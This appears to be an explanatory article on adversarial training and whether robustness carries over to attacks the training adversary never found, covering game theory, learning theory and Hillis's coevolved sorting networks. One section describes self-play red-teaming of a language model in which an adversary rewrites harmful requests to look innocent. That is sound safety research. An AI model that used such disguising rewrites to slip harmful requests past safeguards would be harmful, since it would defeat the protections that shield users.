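# Training a learner against an adversary: does it protect against attacks the adversary never found?

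## What is adversarial training, and what would it mean for it to generalise?

Adversarial training is a machine learning method for making a system harder to fool. Developers pair the system, called the *learner*, with an opponent, called the *adversary*, that earns a reward whenever the learner fails. They then train the learner on the failures the adversary finds. An *attack* is a single input, test case or opposing strategy meant to make the learner fail. Depending on the field, the adversary may be a second population in an evolutionary simulation, the other player in a game, a search procedure that alters images, or a language model that writes prompts.

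The best-known version of adversarial training addresses a security problem. A survey by the US standards agency NIST (2025) reports that in 2004 researchers demonstrated inputs that defeated the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks, making an image classifier mislabel a picture that looked unchanged to a person. NIST defines adversarial training as repeatedly generating such inputs during training and adding them to the training data with their correct labels.

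A learner trained on an attack paired with the right answer will usually handle that attack afterwards. How it will handle attacks the adversary never found is much less certain. In ordinary machine learning, a model generalises if it does well on new data of the same kind as its training data. In adversarial training, "generalise" is ambiguous, because a new attack may come from the same adversary, from a different one, or from one that follows different rules.

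### The training loop

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the loop in which one language model plays both the learner and the adversary. Each round has four steps.

1. The adversary proposes an attack. It starts from a seed request, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. A harmful request gets a more innocent appearance, and a harmless one gets a suspicious appearance.
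2. The learner responds to the rewritten request. It cannot see the reasoning that produced it.
3. A judge, which is another model, scores the exchange. It decides whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the learner refused.
4. The training procedure updates both sides. The learner gains reward for safe responses and loses it for harmful ones, and the adversary receives the opposite. Then the next round begins.

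Training includes harmless requests because otherwise the learner could win every round by refusing everything, and it would look perfectly robust while being useless. The judge therefore also counts the refusal of a harmless request as a win for the adversary. "Safe" here means safe in the judge's estimate, which is the only standard the learner has to learn from.

In other versions the adversary does not learn. For image classifiers, it is often a fixed search procedure that runs afresh against the current learner at each step, so the attacks change as the learner changes.

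### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of such training as a single formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input such as a photograph, $y$ is its correct label and $\theta$ is the learner's adjustable parameters. The loss $L$ is large when the learner gets the answer wrong. The adversary may add any change $\delta$ from a set $S$, such as all changes that alter no pixel by more than a small fixed amount. The formula reads from the inside outwards. For each input, the adversary picks the allowed change that makes the loss largest. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of that loss over all inputs, and the learner adjusts $\theta$ to make this average as small as possible.

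If the learner brings this value down to nearly zero, it withstands practically every change in $S$, including those nobody has tried, because the maximum is taken over all of them. But computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a large neural network. A real adversary searches for harmful changes, and the worst one it finds gives only a lower bound on the maximum. If the highest loss it finds is 0.1 but an untried change would produce a loss of 5, training proceeds as if the maximum were 0.1. Any guarantee about unfound attacks therefore depends on how close the adversary comes to the true maximum.

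The set $S$ is part of the *threat model*, the stated limits on what an adversary may do, know and change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe limits that range from allowing only changes no human could detect, through allowing changes that need only preserve the content of a picture, to allowing any input at all. The limits determine the *attack space*, which is every attack they allow, whether or not anyone has found it.

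### Best responses and exploitability

In the min-max formula the adversary gains exactly what the learner loses, which game theorists call a *zero-sum* game. Suppose a program screens messages to a company's accounts department and has time for one check per message. It can check either the sender or the links, and the attacker can either forge the sender or disguise a link. The program scores +1 if it stops the attack and −1 if it misses it, and the attacker's score is the negative of the program's.

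| Program's score | Attacker forges a sender | Attacker disguises a link |
|---|---|---|
| Program checks senders | +1 | −1 |
| Program checks links | −1 | +1 |

A *best response* is the strategy that does as well as possible against a fixed opponent. If the program always checks senders, the attacker's best response is to disguise a link, and the program scores −1 every time. The program does better by choosing at random what to check. If it checks senders with probability $p$, it averages $2p-1$ against forged senders and $1-2p$ against disguised links. The worse of these two numbers is highest at $p = 1/2$, where both are zero. Zero is the *value* of this game, the average score that each side can guarantee whatever the other does.

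*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2022) defines the *exploitability* of a strategy as the value of the game minus the strategy's worst-case payoff. This is how much an opponent can gain over the value by playing a best response. For the screening program, exploitability is $|2p-1|$. The even mix has an exploitability of 0, a program that checks senders three times in four has 0.5, and one that always checks senders has 1, the highest possible.

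Suppose the training adversary never discovers disguised links, so the right-hand column is missing from its version of the game. Always checking senders then earns +1 in every round, while the even mix averages 0. Training will therefore favour the program that always checks senders, which is also the most exploitable one.

Real conflicts are not always zero-sum. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018)

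 gives the case of a secure building with face recognition. The system loses a little whenever it misidentifies anyone, but an intruder gains nothing from being mistaken for just any other person. He needs one specific mistake. An adversary that earns its reward for every error may therefore spend its effort on errors that no intruder wants.

### Four tests

Whether a learner's robustness "generalises" depends on which attacks the tester uses. There are four tests worth separating, each harder than the one before.

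The easiest replays the attacks from training. A learner that passes has shown that it can remember.

A more demanding test uses new attacks from the same adversary. The tester can let the adversary keep generating attacks, or set some of its attacks aside before training starts and use these *held-out attacks* only for testing. A learner that passes has picked up something that this adversary's attacks have in common. But if the adversary has narrowed to one or a few kinds of attack, which researchers call mode collapse, the test is just as narrow.

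A *fresh adversary* at least partly removes that limitation. The tester freezes the finished learner and trains a new adversary against it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues proposed this in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) for games such as Go, where around $10^{170}$ decision points make an exact best response infeasible to compute. Freezing one player turns a two-player game into a one-player problem, so ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) can search for a good reply. Unlike the old adversary, the new one trains against a learner that no longer changes. Theresulting attack gives only a lower bound on the learner's exploitability, so a failed search does not show that no attack exists. Carlini and colleagues also ask testers to use *adaptive attacks*, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence. They regard success against non-adaptive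 attacks as "necessary but not sufficient".

Attacks of a kind outside the training threat model are the hardest case. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a thick border, so the pirate has no reason to keep his changes invisible. If the filter was trained only against invisible changes, a cropped stream may get through. That wouldn't disprove a claim that the filter is robust to invisible changes, but the broadcast would still be pirated. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, argued for testing against unforeseen attacks because adversaries are unlikely to stay fixed or limit themselves to small changes.

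Passing one of these tests does not imply passing the next. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, put part of the reason into a formula. Let $S$ be the threat model in training and $T$ the one that the real attacker follows. Write $L_S$ and $L_T$ for the learner's expected loss under the worst attack that each allows, and $\hat{L}_S$ for the worst-case loss on the training examples alone. Then

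$$L_T - \hat{L}_S = (L_T - L_S) + (L_S - \hat{L}_S)$$

The difference $L_S - \hat{L}_S$ is the usual gap between a sample and the population it was drawn from. The difference $L_T - L_S$ is the change in loss from facing $T$ after training against $S$. If $T$ lies inside $S$, this change cannot be positive, and the learner has prepared for more than it will face. If $T$ is wider than $S$, then $L_T$ is at least as large as $L_S$, but the training loss alone does not determine how much larger.

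Both differences assume an adversary that finds the true worst case. A real adversary leaves a further gap, between $\hat{L}_S$ and the loss from the attacks it found, and a fresh adversary tests this gap. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) attribute more of the problem in language models to the sample. They contrast the risk over a finite set of training prompts with the risk over everything people might naturally write. A finite set can leave out a request reworded in the past tense, for example.

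### A hundred tricks

This time, the program in the accounts department can make as many checks as it likes. Under the threat model, an attacker can send any message but cannot alter the company's own records. We will assume that the attack space under these rules contains 100 tricks, in ten families of ten. Three of the families are forged senders, disguised links and invented emergencies. During training the adversary finds 12 tricks, all from these three families, and the program learns to block all 12.

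The program could have learnt that in more than one way. It may have memorised the 12 tricks, in which case it blocks only those. It may have learnt to recognise the three families, in which case it blocks 30. Or it may have learnt the principle that nobody should be paid until they have confirmed the request on the telephone number in the company's records, in which case it blocks all 100 tricks in the space.

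| What the program learnt | The 12 known tricks | The other 18 in the same three families | The 70 in the other seven families |
|---|---|---|---|
| The individual tricks | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| The three families | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| The principle | 12 | 18 | 70 |

All three programs score perfectly on the known tricks. New tricks from the same adversary would expose the memoriser, but if that adversary never leaves its three families, its tricks cannot distinguish the program that learned the families from the one that learned the principle. A fresh adversary can separate those two if it uses tricks from other families. Even the program that learned the principle will fail if an attacker changes the telephone number in the records, which is outside the threat model. It will call the attacker, hear his confirmation and pay.

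The training reward is no higher for the better programs either, since any program that blocks all 12 gets the maximum. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Which one the developer gets may then depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random starting point. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of the same problem. The task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, but in the training pictures the stars are also larger and always occupy particular corners. Rules based on shape, size or position all give the right answers, and they can be told apart only on pictures that break the pattern.

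The example also shows why a single percentage can mislead. *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning* (Chong, Tiño and Yao) defines generalisation as a strategy's average performance against all test strategies, which testers can estimate from a random sample. If every trick is equally likely, the three programs score 12%, 30% and 100% on that measure. Exploitability measures the worst case instead. The memoriser and the program that knows three families are equally bad on this second measure, because an attacker needs only one trick that works.

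A fourth program that blocks 99 of the 100 tricks would have an excellent average, and a tester who tries ten different tricks at random would miss the one that works nine times out of ten. An attacker who keeps trying tricks in random order would still find it, after about 50 attempts on average, compared with one or two against the program that knows three families. Timbers and colleagues make a similar point about chess, where a strong player with one losing line is as exploitable as a player who always resigns. It is therefore worth measuring how hard the exploit was to learn as well as whether it exists.

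### Attackers who took no part in training

This matters partly because a released system faces opponents who had no part in its training, who attack differently from the training adversary and who can study the finished system before they act. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender has a significant advantage if the attacker must go first, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. Developers who release a system usually lack this advantage, because they have already made their move.

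*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, describes an imbalance in which the attacker learns from each failed attempt while a fixed defence learns nothing about the attacker. Developers can update the system after each breach. If the number of possible attacks is finite and each one eventually receives a lasting fix, the updates will cover them all, as *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows. But a program that only memorises, and patches one trick after each successful attack, would have to let 88 fraudulent payments through before it had covered all hundred tricks.

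## When does surviving the adversary guarantee anything about unfound attacks?

Patching one trick after each successful attack leaves a program open to every trick it has not yet met. But some theorems from game theory, the study of learning by counterexample, and statistics give conditions under which success against an adversary also covers attacks that nobody has tried. Each theorem relies on an assumption about the adversary that a real one may not satisfy.

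### Equilibrium in zero-sum games

An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. If the learner in a zero-sum game plays its equilibrium strategy, no opponent can gain more than the value of the game, because the adversary's equilibrium strategy earns that value and is already a best response. The screening program's even mix of checks is an equilibrium strategy.

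The guarantee covers every strategy in the game, including those no adversary has ever played, but not moves that the rules leave out. It also does not mean that the learner does well. If the value of another screening game corresponds to a quarter of the fraudulent messages getting through, an equilibrium program for that game may let through a quarter of them.

Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds an equilibrium from the whole table of scores, but for many games that table is too large to write out. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) addresses this problem for a robot that must cross a building while an opponent hides sensors in it. Its *double oracle* method builds up the table piece by piece. Each side has an *oracle*, a procedure that takes a fixed opposing strategy and returns a best response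 to it.

1. Start with one strategy for each side.
2. Solve the small game in which each side may use only the strategies collected so far. The solution gives each side a mix of strategies.
3. Run each side's oracle against the other side's mix. The oracles search the full game, including strategies that neither side has collected.
4. Add the two replies to the collections and return to step 2. Stop when neither reply is new.

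The replies in step 3 also bound the value of the full game, measured as the learner's score. The learner's current mix does worst against the adversary's best reply, so the value is at least the score it gets there. No strategy does better against the adversary's current mix than the learner's best reply, so the value is at most that reply's score. When neither reply is new, both bounds equal the value of the small game, so the learner's mix is an equilibrium strategy for the full game. If there are finitely many strategies, the method must eventually stop, because at worst it adds them all.

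*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) points out that rock-paper-scissors is such a worst case. If both sides start with rock, both oracles return paper. In the game with only rock and paper, both sides always play paper, so the oracles return scissors. The method reaches the even mix of all three only after scissors is added. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the exploitability of the learner's strategy is 1 after the first solution, still 1 after the second, and 0 after the third. An adversary can therefore keep finding new attacks for some time without the learner becoming any harder to beat.

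In the robot problem, on a map of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible sensor placements, the double oracle method took 47 rounds and 8.4 seconds, while linear programming on the whole table took 104.2 seconds. Each round adds at most one placement, so the opponent had collected at most 48 of the 328 when the method stopped. The robot's plan had a guarantee that still held against the other 280 or more, because the opponent's oracle checked every placement against the robot's current mix of strategies before choosing one.

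### When the best response is only approximate

An exhaustive check is infeasible in a game such as full-scale poker, because a strategy has to specify what to do in every situation that could arise. Lanctot and colleagues replaced the exact oracles with reinforcement learning and called the result *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. PSRO keeps a collection of policies (complete ways of playing) for each player, plays them against one another to estimate a table of scores, and uses the table to compute a mix of policies. It then trains a new policy against opponents drawn from that mix and adds it to the collection.

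The trained policy is only an approximate best response. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that training is not guaranteed to find a good one, especially in complex tasks. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) still describes the best-response step as approximate.

The guarantee can fail when the search misses a strategy. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the search never finds scissors. Both sides settle on paper, neither side's search finds anything better, and the method stops. The upper and lower limits on the game's value both appear to be zero, as they would at a true equilibrium. But the learner always plays paper, so an opponent who knows about scissors wins every round.

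An approximate oracle would do much less harm if its margin of error were known. If both oracles always came within 0.05 points of the best possible reply, the final strategy would have an exploitability of at most 0.1, because each oracle can shift one of the two limits by 0.05. Reinforcement learning guarantees no such margin, and strong Go programs kept weaknesses that their training had not exposed.

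Lanctot and colleagues could measure the shortfall in Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck that is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. PSRO's exploitability fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. A rival method, neural fictitious self-play, improved more slowly at first but ended with lower exploitability. PSRO nevertheless did better against a fixed set of poker programs. Testing only against those programs would therefore have favoured PSRO, even though a best-responding opponent could exploit it more.

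The same paper also measured how badly simpler training can fail. Pairs of players learned a game of laser tag together, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. When the researchers matched players from separate training runs that differed only in their random starting point, average reward fell by 34.2% on the smallest map and by 71.7% on the largest. For players trained with a parallel version of PSRO, it fell by 5.5% and 15.0%. This is a large improvement against unfamiliar partners, but the figures are averages over similarly trained players, so they set no limit on how much a player could lose to an opponent determined to exploit it.

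Exact oracles would not have supplied such a limit in laser tag either, because the game is not zero-sum. One player gains a point for a tag and the other loses nothing. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the theory of PSRO centres on two-player zero-sum games and that its guarantees do not hold beyond them. In other games, an equilibrium strategy may work well for a player only if the others follow the same equilibrium.

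### Learning from counterexamples

Counterexamples can teach a learner a rule that is correct on every input, including inputs it has never seen. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) studied learners that ask questions about an unknown rule. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete rule and either learns that it is correct or receives a counterexample, an input the rule gets wrong.

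Suppose a screening program has a list of 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) candidate rules for telling fraudulent messages from genuine ones, and exactly one of them is correct. The *halving algorithm* keeps every rule that agrees with the counterexamples so far and proposes their majority vote. If the vote is wrong about a message, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong about it too, and the program removes them. After $k$ counterexamples, at most $2^{20-k}$ rules are left. After 20, at most one is left, and it must be the correct rule, because the program never removes that one.

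Twenty counterexamples are few compared with the 88 fraudulent payments that the memorising program would let through. The difference comes from what the learner assumes at the start. A memoriser assumes nothing about how one trick relates to another, which is equivalent to starting with a list of every possible rule for sorting the hundred tricks into harmful and harmless. With that list of $2^{100}$ rules, the halving algorithm may need 100 counterexamples. Counterexamples teach a learner about unseen attacks only if its list rules out most ways of classifying them.

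The argument also requires an adversary that finds an error whenever one exists. Suppose the adversary produces six counterexamples and then no more, leaving up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) rules on the list. The current vote must be correct if the adversary is perfect, but an imperfect adversary may have missed an error. The remaining rules may then disagree about any message outside the six.

Most developers adjust the parameters of a fixed type of model, so they may be unable to deploy the majority vote of a list of rules, which need not be on the list itself. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, give an example of how many more counterexamples this restriction can require. Suppose there are $n$ possible messages and each candidate rule flags exactly one of them. Whenever the learner proposes a wrong rule, the adversary can return the message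 that the rule flagged, which shows only that this message was harmless. A learner that can propose only rules on the list may therefore need $n-1$ counterexamples. With $2^{20}$ messages, that is 1,048,575, compared with at most 20 if it can propose majority votes.

A less hostile adversary would help much more. Each rule flags one message, so a wrong rule and the correct rule disagree about two messages. If the adversary picks between these at random, it reveals the correct rule half the time, and the learner finishes after a few rounds on average. Braverman and colleagues extend this to every *symmetric* adversary, one that would choose the same counterexample if the proposed rule and the correct rule swapped places. Against such an adversary, a learner that proposes only rules from its list needs, on average, a number of counterexamples proportional to the list's *Littlestone dimension*.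 This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time. The halving algorithm shows that it is at most 20 for a list of $2^{20}$ rules.

### Passing a random sample of attacks

Even if nobody can certify that the adversary finds every error, a developer can count how many of its attacks the learner withstands. Suppose the adversary is fixed and draws each attack independently from the same distribution. The learner searches its $2^{20}$ rules and picks one that handles all $n$ attacks correctly. The developer wants to be 99% sure that this rule errs on at most 1% of the adversary's future attacks.

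Call a rule bad if it errs on more than 1% of them. A given bad rule handles one random attack correctly with probability below 0.99, and $n$ of them with probability below $0.99^n$. There are at most $2^{20}$ bad rules, so the probability that any of them gets through is below $2^{20} \times 0.99^n$. The developer needs this to be no more than 0.01. Since $0.99^n$ is at most $e^{-0.01n}$, it is enough that

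$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 2^{20} + \ln 100}{0.01} \ =\ \frac{13.86 + 4.61}{0.01} \ \approx\ 1{,}850$$

In general, with $N$ rules, a permitted error rate of $\varepsilon$ and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, the number of attacks required is $n \ge (\ln N + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, doubling the number of rules adds only about 69 attacks, while halving the permitted error rate doubles the requirement.

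This conclusion is weaker than it may look, even for the adversary in question, because a 1% error rate is an average. An attacker who could draw 100 attacks from the same source would have up to a 63% chance of getting at least one through, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

For any other adversary, the result depends on how much its attacks overlap with the training adversary's. If the new adversary uses no attack more than ten times as often as the training adversary does, the rule errs on at most 10% of the new adversary's attacks. If it uses attacks that the training adversary never produces, there is no bound. Among the hundred tricks, a training adversary that uses only its three families could supply 1,850 attacks, or a million, and the chosen rule could still fail on all 70 tricks in the other seven families.

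### Estimating how much is still unseen

A related calculation, the *Good-Turing estimate*, approximates the probability that the adversary's next attack will be of a new kind. If a tester has sorted 1,000 attacks into kinds, and 40 of them are the only ones of their kind, the estimate is 40/1,000, or 4%.

This works because each of the 1,000 attacks was equally likely to arrive last. An attack arriving last would be new if none of the other 999 was of its kind, which is true of exactly 40 attacks. So 40 in 1,000, or 4%, is an unbiased estimate of the chance that the thousandth attack is new, and the chance for the next attack is nearly the same.

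McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* derives a confidence interval for the probability that the next draw is something not yet seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a later guarantee for $N$ independent draws from one distribution. The chance that this probability exceeds its average over such samples by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-N\varepsilon^2}$, and the same bound applies to falling short. For 1,000 attacks and a gap of five percentage points, the bound is about 8% in each direction. It holds for every distribution, so the typical error is smaller.

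Software testers use the same estimate with *fuzzers*, programs that run other software on many generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats the behaviours that a fuzzer triggers like species in an ecological survey. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared, the estimate gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input will expose one. *STADS* limits the claim to errors within the fuzzer's search space. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the idea to deployed machine learning systems and extends it to include situations that came up too rarely in the data for reliable performance, as well as those that never came up.

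During adversarial training, an adversary may narrow to three kinds of attack and repeat each hundreds of times. No kind then occurs only once, so the estimate is zero. Zero is a fair forecast of whether the adversary's next attack will be of a new kind, but a developer could easily mistake it for evidence that few kinds of attack remain unfound. The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a kind. If every difference in wording counts as a new kind, all 1,000 attacks may be unique, and the estimate rises to 100%.

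### Robustness to a known set of changes

In the min-max problem, the learner must handle both new examples, such as photographs, and every permitted change to them. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) asked when this is possible, given independent training examples and a full description of the permitted changes.

Their answer depends on the *VC dimension* of the class of rules the learner starts with. This is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. For a list of $2^{20}$ rules, it is at most 20. If the VC dimension is finite, some method can learn to be robust to any specified set of changes. The obvious method is to choose the rule with the fewest failures under the worst permitted changes to the training examples, but this can fail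 even when the VC dimension is 1.

The construction behind this result uses a class of rules that all label a collection of photographs correctly. Each rule has blind spots among the altered versions of some of these photographs, and no two rules share a blind spot. The learner can find a rule with no blind spots near its training photographs, but that rule may still have many near photographs that arrive later. For any number of training examples, Montasser and colleagues construct a case in which a perfectly robust rule exists, yet every learner that must choose from the class has at least a one in seven chance of a robust error above one eighth. A majority vote can avoid the problem, because the other rules outvote each rule at its blind spots.

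Montasser and colleagues' 2019 method could need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension, and *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as exponential. Two papers in 2026 independently proved that the number of examples needs to grow only in proportion to the VC dimension. Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* trains many robust rules on random resamples of the data and takes their majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* takes a vote among rules trained on random subsets that keep each example with probability one half. It also proves an optimal rate for the case in which no rule in the class is perfectly robust.

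Hanneke and Shaeiri bound how often the vote fails on examples left out of training. If a perfectly robust rule exists, a rule trained on a subset predicts correctly on every permitted change to the examples in that subset. So if the vote fails on an example it did not train on, the wrong votes must come from subsets that omitted it. A class with a small VC dimension can produce only a limited number of different patterns of error, which limits the number of these failures. When each example is left out in turn and the vote is tested on the worst permitted change to it, the vote fails on at most $60d$ examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension, however large the sample.

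When a perfectly robust rule exists, the number of examples required is at most a constant times $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. This has the same form as the calculation that gave 1,850, with $d$ in place of $\ln N$. Learning without an adversary has the same rate. Robustness to a known set of changes therefore requires no more examples than ordinary accuracy, up to a constant factor, in the worst case over all distributions of data.

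For some data distributions, robust learning can still require many more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite an example by Schmidt and colleagues in which the number of examples needed for ordinary learning doesn't depend on the data's dimension, while the number needed for robust learning grows roughly with the square root of the dimension.

The 2026 theorems also assume that the inner maximum in the min-max formula is solved exactly, which is the hardest step for real adversaries. Each rule in the vote must come from a procedure that accounts for every permitted change to each training example. Montasser describes practical adversarial training as a heuristic for this procedure. He also shows that the number of times a learner must run the procedure can be exponential in the VC dimension, however many examples are available. For some classes with a VC dimension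 of 10, the number is 2,047.

Practice has so far fallen well short of the theory. Hanneke and Shaeiri point to *robust overfitting*, in which further adversarial training lowers the loss on training examples but reduces robustness on new ones. They suggest that voting methods like theirs might reduce this overfitting, but leave this to be tested experimentally.

### When nobody can describe the changes

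Often no one can write down the permitted changes. "Any image that looks the same to a person" is a sensible limit, but a training procedure can't search all such images exactly. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, therefore asked what a learner can achieve if it knows the permitted changes only through an attacker. The table compares their results with those for a known set. All four rows assume that some rule in the class withstands the attacks in question.

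| What the learner has | What it can guarantee | What the class of rules needs |
|---|---|---|
| A full description of the permitted changes | Few errors under any permitted change | Finite VC dimension |
| A perfect attacker, which finds a harmful change whenever one exists | Few errors under any permitted change | Finite Littlestone dimension |
| An imperfect attacker that does not learn or adapt | Few errors against that attacker | Finite Littlestone dimension |
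| A live attacker, and the right answer after each attack | A limit on the total number of successful attacks | Finite Littlestone dimension |

With a perfect attacker, the simplest method closely resembles ordinary adversarial training. The learner goes through its training examples, asks the attacker for a harmful change to each one, and updates whenever the attacker finds one. It stops after a full pass in which the attacker finds none. Because the attacker is perfect, the learned rule must then withstand every permitted change to the training examples. With enough examples, the robustness extends to new ones.

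Learning by querying an attacker is harder than learning from a description of its possible attacks. For example, a rule might hold every payment above a threshold, with $2^{20}$ possible thresholds. The VC dimension of these rules is 1, because none of them can hold the smaller of two payments and release the larger. But an adversary can force 20 mistakes by repeatedly asking about a payment in the middle of the remaining range and declaring each answer wrong, so the Littlestone dimension is 20. It grows without limit as the thresholds become finer. Montasser and colleagues prove that, with $2^{20}$ thresholds, a learner that already knows everything about ordinary payments may still need about ten queries to a perfect attacker to find out what the attacker can do.

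If a learner updates after every successful attack, a live attacker can succeed no more times than the maximum number of mistakes the learner can make on any sequence of examples. For the halving algorithm with $2^{20}$ rules, that maximum is 20. The limit holds whether the attacker is weak or strong, even if it changes its methods, and it doesn't require a description of the permitted changes. But the learner must find out the right answer after each successful attack, and those attacks may happen after release.

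A developer who must finish training before release, and who has only an imperfect attacker, gets a much weaker guarantee. The sampling argument does not apply directly, because the attacks change whenever the learner's rule does. Montasser and colleagues therefore release a rule only after it has withstood a long enough run of attacks. The halving algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes, so it proposes at most 21 rules. A rule that fails against more than 1% of attacks has less than a 0.05% chance of withstanding 765 in a row, so the chance that any such rule among the 21 does so is below 1%. The developer can therefore release the first rule to survive 765 consecutive attacks, which will take at most about 16,000 attacks.

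The released rule has a guarantee against that attacker as long as the attacker's methods stay the same. A stronger attacker working within the same limits may succeed far more often. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues knew of no formal guarantee for ordinary adversarial training, even against new attacks from the procedure that supplied the training attacks. They left open when robustness to one attacker carries over to another.

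## What happened when solutions were evolved against their own tests?

It is usually impossible to check whether a learner withstands the attacks its adversary never found, because nobody can try them all. Sorting networks are an exception, because a theorem makes it possible to check them against every input. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, evolved sorting networks against a second population made up of tests. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, describes this as the first successful use of *coevolution* to solve problems. In coevolution, an individual's fitness depends on other individuals that are also evolving.

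### Sorting 16 numbers

A sorting network is a list of comparisons that stays the same whatever numbers it is sorting. Each comparison takes the numbers in two given positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For example, a network can sort three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Designers want as few comparisons as possible.

Hillis gave each network a genome with 60 places. Each place held two entries, like a pair of chromosomes, and each entry named two positions to compare. The network made one comparison where the entries matched and both where they differed, so it had between 60 and 120 comparisons. All the networks started with the same 32 comparisons, which most of the best known designs share, and the rest were random.

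The networks were placed on a grid. In every generation, the computer scored each network by the share of test lists it sorted correctly and removed the worse half. The survivors mated with near neighbours, and their offspring inherited a mixture of both parents' genomes with occasional random changes.

At first the tests were random lists. Hillis ran 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, and the best one had 65 comparisons. He noticed that populations got stuck on designs they could improve only by first getting worse. He also noticed that after the first few generations, nearly every network sorted most of the tests, so the scores hardly distinguished better networks from worse ones.

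Hillis then let the tests evolve too, as a second population. Each test set contained 10 to 20 lists and shared a grid point with one network. The network was scored on how many of the lists it sorted, and the test set on how many the network failed to sort. Hillis called the networks hosts and the test sets parasites; they correspond to the learner and the adversary. The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons.

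| Network for 16 inputs | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Best design known in 1962 | 65 |
| Best network evolved against random tests | 65 |
| Best design known in 1964 | 63 |
| Best network evolved against evolving tests | 61 |
| Best design known since 1969 | 60 |

*Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*, a list kept by Dobbelaere, still gives 60 comparators as the record, although the proven lower bound is 57.

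Hillis attributes the improvement to pressure on common designs. Once a flawed network had spread through much of the population, test sets that exposed its flaw scored well and multiplied. The networks therefore did not get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations. Because the surviving tests were difficult, each network also needed only a few per generation, which saved computing time.

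The saving allowed the runs with evolving tests to go on for longer, which may account for part of their advantage. Hillis gives only the best network from each method. He describes the runs with evolving tests as consistently better and faster, but does not report how much the results varied.

### Checking every input

There are about 21 trillion ways to order 16 different numbers. Under the *zero-one principle*, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list of numbers, so it isn't necessary to try them all.

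To see why, suppose a network wrongly leaves a 7 ahead of a 4. Now replace every number above 4 in the original list with 1 and every other number with 0. This never reverses the order of two numbers, so each comparison has the same effect as before, and the network leaves a 1 ahead of a 0. A network that fails on any list of numbers therefore also fails on some list of zeros and ones. With 16 positions there are $2^{16}$ = 65,536 such lists, few enough for a computer to try them all.

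The three-number network shows how easily a flaw can go unnoticed. Without its last comparison, it still sorts seven of the eight possible lists of zeros and ones. It fails only on 1, 1, 0, which it turns into 1, 0, 1.

A network that passes the full check has no failures left for any adversary to find. In the example of the hundred tricks, it would be the program that learned the principle. Hillis's networks were tested on at most 20 lists per generation, but selection could still produce one that sorted all 65,536 correctly, because a network is a short sequence of comparisons and can't store a separate answer to each test.

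The check also gives an exact value for Chong, Tiño and Yao's measure of generalisation, which for a 16-input network is the share of the 65,536 lists it sorts. A network that fails on one list scores 99.998%, and a random sample of 1,000 lists would leave out that list more than 98% of the time.

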